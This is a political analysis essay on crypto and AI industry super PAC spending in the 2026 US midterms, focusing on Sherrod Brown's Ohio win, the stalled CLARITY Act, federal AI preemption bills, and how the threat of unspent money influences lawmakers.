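Husted lost by about five points with crypto's help. Whether that help backfired depends on how he would have done without it.

| Invented result without crypto's money | Effect of the money | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Husted loses by seven | Gained him two points | It helped, but not enough |
| Husted loses by five | None | It was wasted |
| Husted loses by three | Cost him two points | It backfired |

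All three possibilities produce the same headline on election night, and neither Gizmodo nor In These Times offered evidence that would distinguish the possibility in the last row from the other two.

*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, reports an experiment on how voters react to learning who paid for an advertisement. An attack advertisement from an unfamiliar outside group worked better than the same attack from a candidate. When people also learned about the group's donors, the two were about equally effective, so disclosure weakened the group's advertisement but did not make it backfire.

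A backlash is possible because the technology industry may be a less popular donor than those in the experiment, and because Andrews and Brown gave voters far more than a short notice about who was paying. A campaign or a university could test for one fairly cheaply by showing some voters Leading the Future's advertisement for Graham, others the advertisement followed by Andrews's attack on its donors, and a third group neither. A fourth group would need to see an attack on Graham's support for data centres that didn't mention the donors, so that researchers could distinguish dislike of the policy from dislike of the donors. No one has published such a test for 2026.

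The spending could also have backfired in a broader sense. Industries spend money on elections to get friendlier laws, so any extra votes that crypto won for Husted were worthless to it once he had lost. But its attacks on Brown may affect how he treats the industry. Brown will serve until January 2029, according to *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026). If the attacks make him and other Democrats more hostile to crypto, the industry could end up worse off than if it had stayed out, even if every advertisement gained Husted votes.

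## What the companies and the new Congress have done since the vote

The day after the vote, Fairshake gave no sign of wanting to make peace with the Democrats. Its spokesman, Geoff Vetter, told Lang and Price that new and current members of Congress would have to choose whether to "protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress". The network also said that "'28 is a new map", presumably meaning that different Senate seats will be up in 2028 and that Republicans may face a friendlier electorate.

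The new Congress does not meet until 3 January 2027, so by early December it had not voted on anything. The companies and their super PACs had issued statements and still had money to spend. Almost everything published about future laws and inquiries was a forecast.

Fairshake can afford to make threats. It had $67 million left, slightly more than the $64 million it carried over from 2024. That would pay for another campaign as large as the one it ran in Ohio, or five times over for its 2024 campaigns against Katie Porter, Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush. Those three campaigns made the network's reputation and cost $13.4 million altogether.

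Others in the industry were gloomier. The Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, called Sherrod Brown's return a major setback, according to EconoTimes' *Brown’s Ohio Win Is a Setback for Crypto, Digital Chamber Says* (2026). The group thought Brown's interest in consumer protection, bank regulation and illicit finance could influence the whole party's approach to crypto. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told clients the results were "souring the political environment for crypto".

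Bitcoin fell overnight but recovered to more than $80,000 the next day. Traders had plenty of warning that Democrats might win. In September, the economist Paul Krugman noted that the analyst G. Elliott Morris gave Democrats a 97% chance of winning the House and two-to-one odds of winning the Senate (Krugman 2026, *Will Crypto Crash the Blue Wave?*).

### The CLARITY Act and the committees

Outgoing members of Congress keep their seats until 3 January, a period known as the lame-duck session. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then expires, and its supporters have to introduce it again. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, used the first weeks of the session to argue for the CLARITY Act, which the Senate had blocked in September.

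Lummis said the bill would help prevent market abuse. Senators had never voted separately on its rules against market manipulation, because the September vote was only on whether to take up the bill (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026). Lummis also said the bill closed a loophole for tokens that Democrats had complained about (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026).

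The crypto exchange Bybit and DefiLlama Research considered passage of the CLARITY Act before January possible but unlikely, according to a report cited in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026). They thought the outgoing Senate was more likely to confirm people to run regulatory agencies, which takes only a simple majority, or to pass narrower changes to crypto taxes. Joseph Chalom, chief executive of the crypto company Sharplink, expected the bill to stay stalled until 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*, 2026).

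The bill would be much harder to pass in January. In September, it needed at least seven Democratic votes even if every Republican supported it. Republicans will hold only 44 to 46 seats in the new Senate, depending on which count of the results is right, so the same bill would need 14 to 16 Democratic votes.

The bill would also have to get past the new chairs of the two Senate committees with the most influence over it, who could both be among crypto's best-known critics. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, will probably become its chair. EconoTimes also reports that Brown could be in line to chair the Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC, the agency that the industry wants as its main regulator.

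Committee chairs can also open inquiries. Lang and Price expected the industry to face more oversight and possibly investigations, particularly into its ties to Trump. When asked before the results about possible Democratic inquiries into the president's crypto business, Stu Alderoty, Ripple's chief legal officer, said, "I think the writing is on the wall." Democrats will not control any committee until January, so these inquiries are still a prospect.

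Alderoty also said the difference in crypto's position from two years earlier was "night and day". Losing Congress does not undo the GENIUS Act, and Trump's appointees can keep writing rules. People in the industry told EconoTimes that existing laws and agency rules could still settle some questions about stablecoins and tokenised stocks (company shares that trade as crypto tokens). But a later administration can rewrite an agency's rules much more easily than Congress can repeal a law, so agency rules are a poor substitute for the CLARITY Act.

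Stand With Crypto, the advocacy group linked to Coinbase, rated 19 of the candidates who won Senate races in November as friendly to crypto and eight as hostile. If the ratings are fair, the winners are not generally anti-crypto despite the Democrats' victory, and some Democrats might support a different bill.

The count is weaker evidence that the industry can get the laws it wants. It covers only the roughly one-third of Senate seats that were up for election, and a senator who likes crypto in general can still reject a particular bill. No Democrat voted to advance the CLARITY Act in September, not even Elissa Slotkin or Ruben Gallego, whom crypto PACs had supported heavily in 2024. The count also doesn't show that the industry's money elected any of the 19.

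### AI groups and a national law

Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, according to Stan. Stan also cites a WIRED article headlined *The Biggest Pro-AI Super PAC Network Didn't Really Impact the Midterms*. The network's plans for the money are unclear. Before the vote, Hashim and Irwin expected the network to return in 2028 with a more partisan strategy.

Much will depend on Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who have given the network $25 million each. Greg Brockman and Ron Conway backed away from it before the vote. None of these donors has promised to stay out of the next elections, and neither has Elon Musk, although he feels foolish about his own spending.

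Supporters of stricter AI rules treated the result as a victory. Public First called it a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, responded to the Senate results with *The pro-human movement is winning*, a statement by its head of US policy (Kleinman, 2026). Both groups have an interest in persuading politicians that voters are on their side. If WIRED is right that Leading the Future barely affected the elections, its defeats are weak evidence of what voters think about AI regulation.

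*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) is more cautious, and notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. It still suggests that the elections could be a turning point for the industry, and links a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares in the days after the vote to the prospect of a Democratic Congress. Shares in companies such as Apple, whose business depends less on AI policy, also fell, so investors may have had other worries too.

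The main unfinished business is a national law that would override state AI rules. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

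In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan again among its supporters. The bill would impose requirements on developers of the most advanced models according to their size, including independent audits, assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious safety incidents. It would also set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

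A bill like this could give both AI networks part of what they want. Leading the Future would get a national rulebook, and Public First would get federal safeguards in return for accepting weaker state powers. They could still disagree about how strict the safeguards should be and which state laws would survive.

Smith does not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws, but thinks they could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Both parts of that forecast are plausible because neither side can pass a law alone. Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote, and Trump can veto them. The industry is therefore unlikely to get a law that overrides the states without adding serious safeguards. If negotiations fail, the existing state laws will stay in force.

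### How unspent money can change a vote

The industries' influence over these negotiations depends partly on money they have not spent. A super PAC can influence members of Congress by threatening to spend against them, and if the threat works, it never has to spend the money.

For a member considering a vote against the industry, the threat has a rough price:

*Expected cost of opposing the industry = chance of becoming a target × loss in the chance of re-election if targeted*

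Suppose a member of Congress thinks a vote against a crypto bill has a 20% chance of prompting a large campaign from Fairshake, and that such a campaign would reduce the member's chance of re-election by ten percentage points. On average, the vote would then reduce that chance by two points. If the member concludes from the results in Ohio that the campaign would do only half as much damage, the average reduction falls to one point.

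The threat of losing one point may still be enough to keep the member from opposing the crypto bill. Few voters care about crypto policy, so opposing the bill might gain the member only half a point. Many voters dislike data centres, however, and if opposing the AI industry on that issue gained the member three points, the same threat would fail both before and after November. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a super PAC can frighten politicians less than it once did and still get its way on an issue that voters ignore.

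The threat also has to be selective. Members must believe that the industry will spare them if they support it and has enough money to punish them if they don't. Democrats who vote together are much harder to threaten than one who opposes the industry alone. If Fairshake divided its $67 million among all the Democrats in the new Senate, it would have about $1.2 million for each, a tiny sum in a competitive race.

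That may help explain the September vote on the CLARITY Act. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) described a "once-formidable political machine" that had failed to buy support for its main bill despite record spending. The vote came seven weeks before the elections, when Fairshake still had plenty of money, so the threat of its spending had failed to deter the bill's opponents even before Brown won. Yet a week later, Krugman, also a critic of the industry, was still calling it extraordinarily successful at buying political influence.

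### Whether November weakened the threat

White thinks it did. She argues that much of the crypto PACs' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that this dominance is now much diminished. Brown is the obvious example, but Juliana Stratton, La Shawn Ford and Oliver Gilbert also won in November after crypto PACs spent about $15 million against them in the primaries. All four can now tell worried colleagues from experience that a candidate can survive such a campaign.

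The national swing helped Brown, but politicians had never weighed the evidence carefully when deciding whether to fear Fairshake, so the network could lose its reputation as easily as it had gained it.

Some winners also seemed happy to antagonise the technology industry. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects examples from victory speeches. Brown said, "I do not work for data centers," and Annie Andrews promised that South Carolina's communities would make their own decisions, not "the billionaires or data center companies". Hendrix chose speeches that mentioned these subjects, so the collection cannot show how common such attacks were. Criticising an industry is easy on election night, especially for a senator like Andrews, who will not face voters again until 2032.

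The primaries are the main reason to think the threat survived. Of the money crypto PACs spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, 64% went to races that turned out the way they wanted, and many members from safe seats have more to fear from a primary than from a general election. A few million dollars also has much more effect in a House primary than it did in Ohio. A Democrat from a safe district may pay more attention to the defeat of Al Green, the crypto sceptic in Houston, than to Brown's victory, even though Green's opponent was already the favourite.

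The size of the Democratic victory may make the threat more effective in some general elections too. Democrats won at least 44 more House seats than they held before the vote, many of them probably in districts that a Republican could win in a more ordinary year. The members who won those seats face reelection in 2028, perhaps without a large national swing to help them. They have more reason to avoid a well-funded enemy than a senator with a six-year term has, and voting for a crypto bill may look like an easy way to do it.

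Brown is finishing JD Vance's term, so he must run again in 2028 if he wants to stay in the Senate. Fairshake could spend against him for a third time, or it may decide that another defeat would damage its reputation more than leaving him alone would.

Leading the Future poses a weaker threat to politicians. Its remaining $20 million would pay for only two more campaigns like the one against Alex Bores, and politicians who support AI regulation can expect some voters to approve. The network might still influence a member of Congress who has no strong view on state AI laws and faces a difficult primary. But Bores's defeat is a poor warning to other politicians, because the candidate who beat him had sponsored the same AI law.
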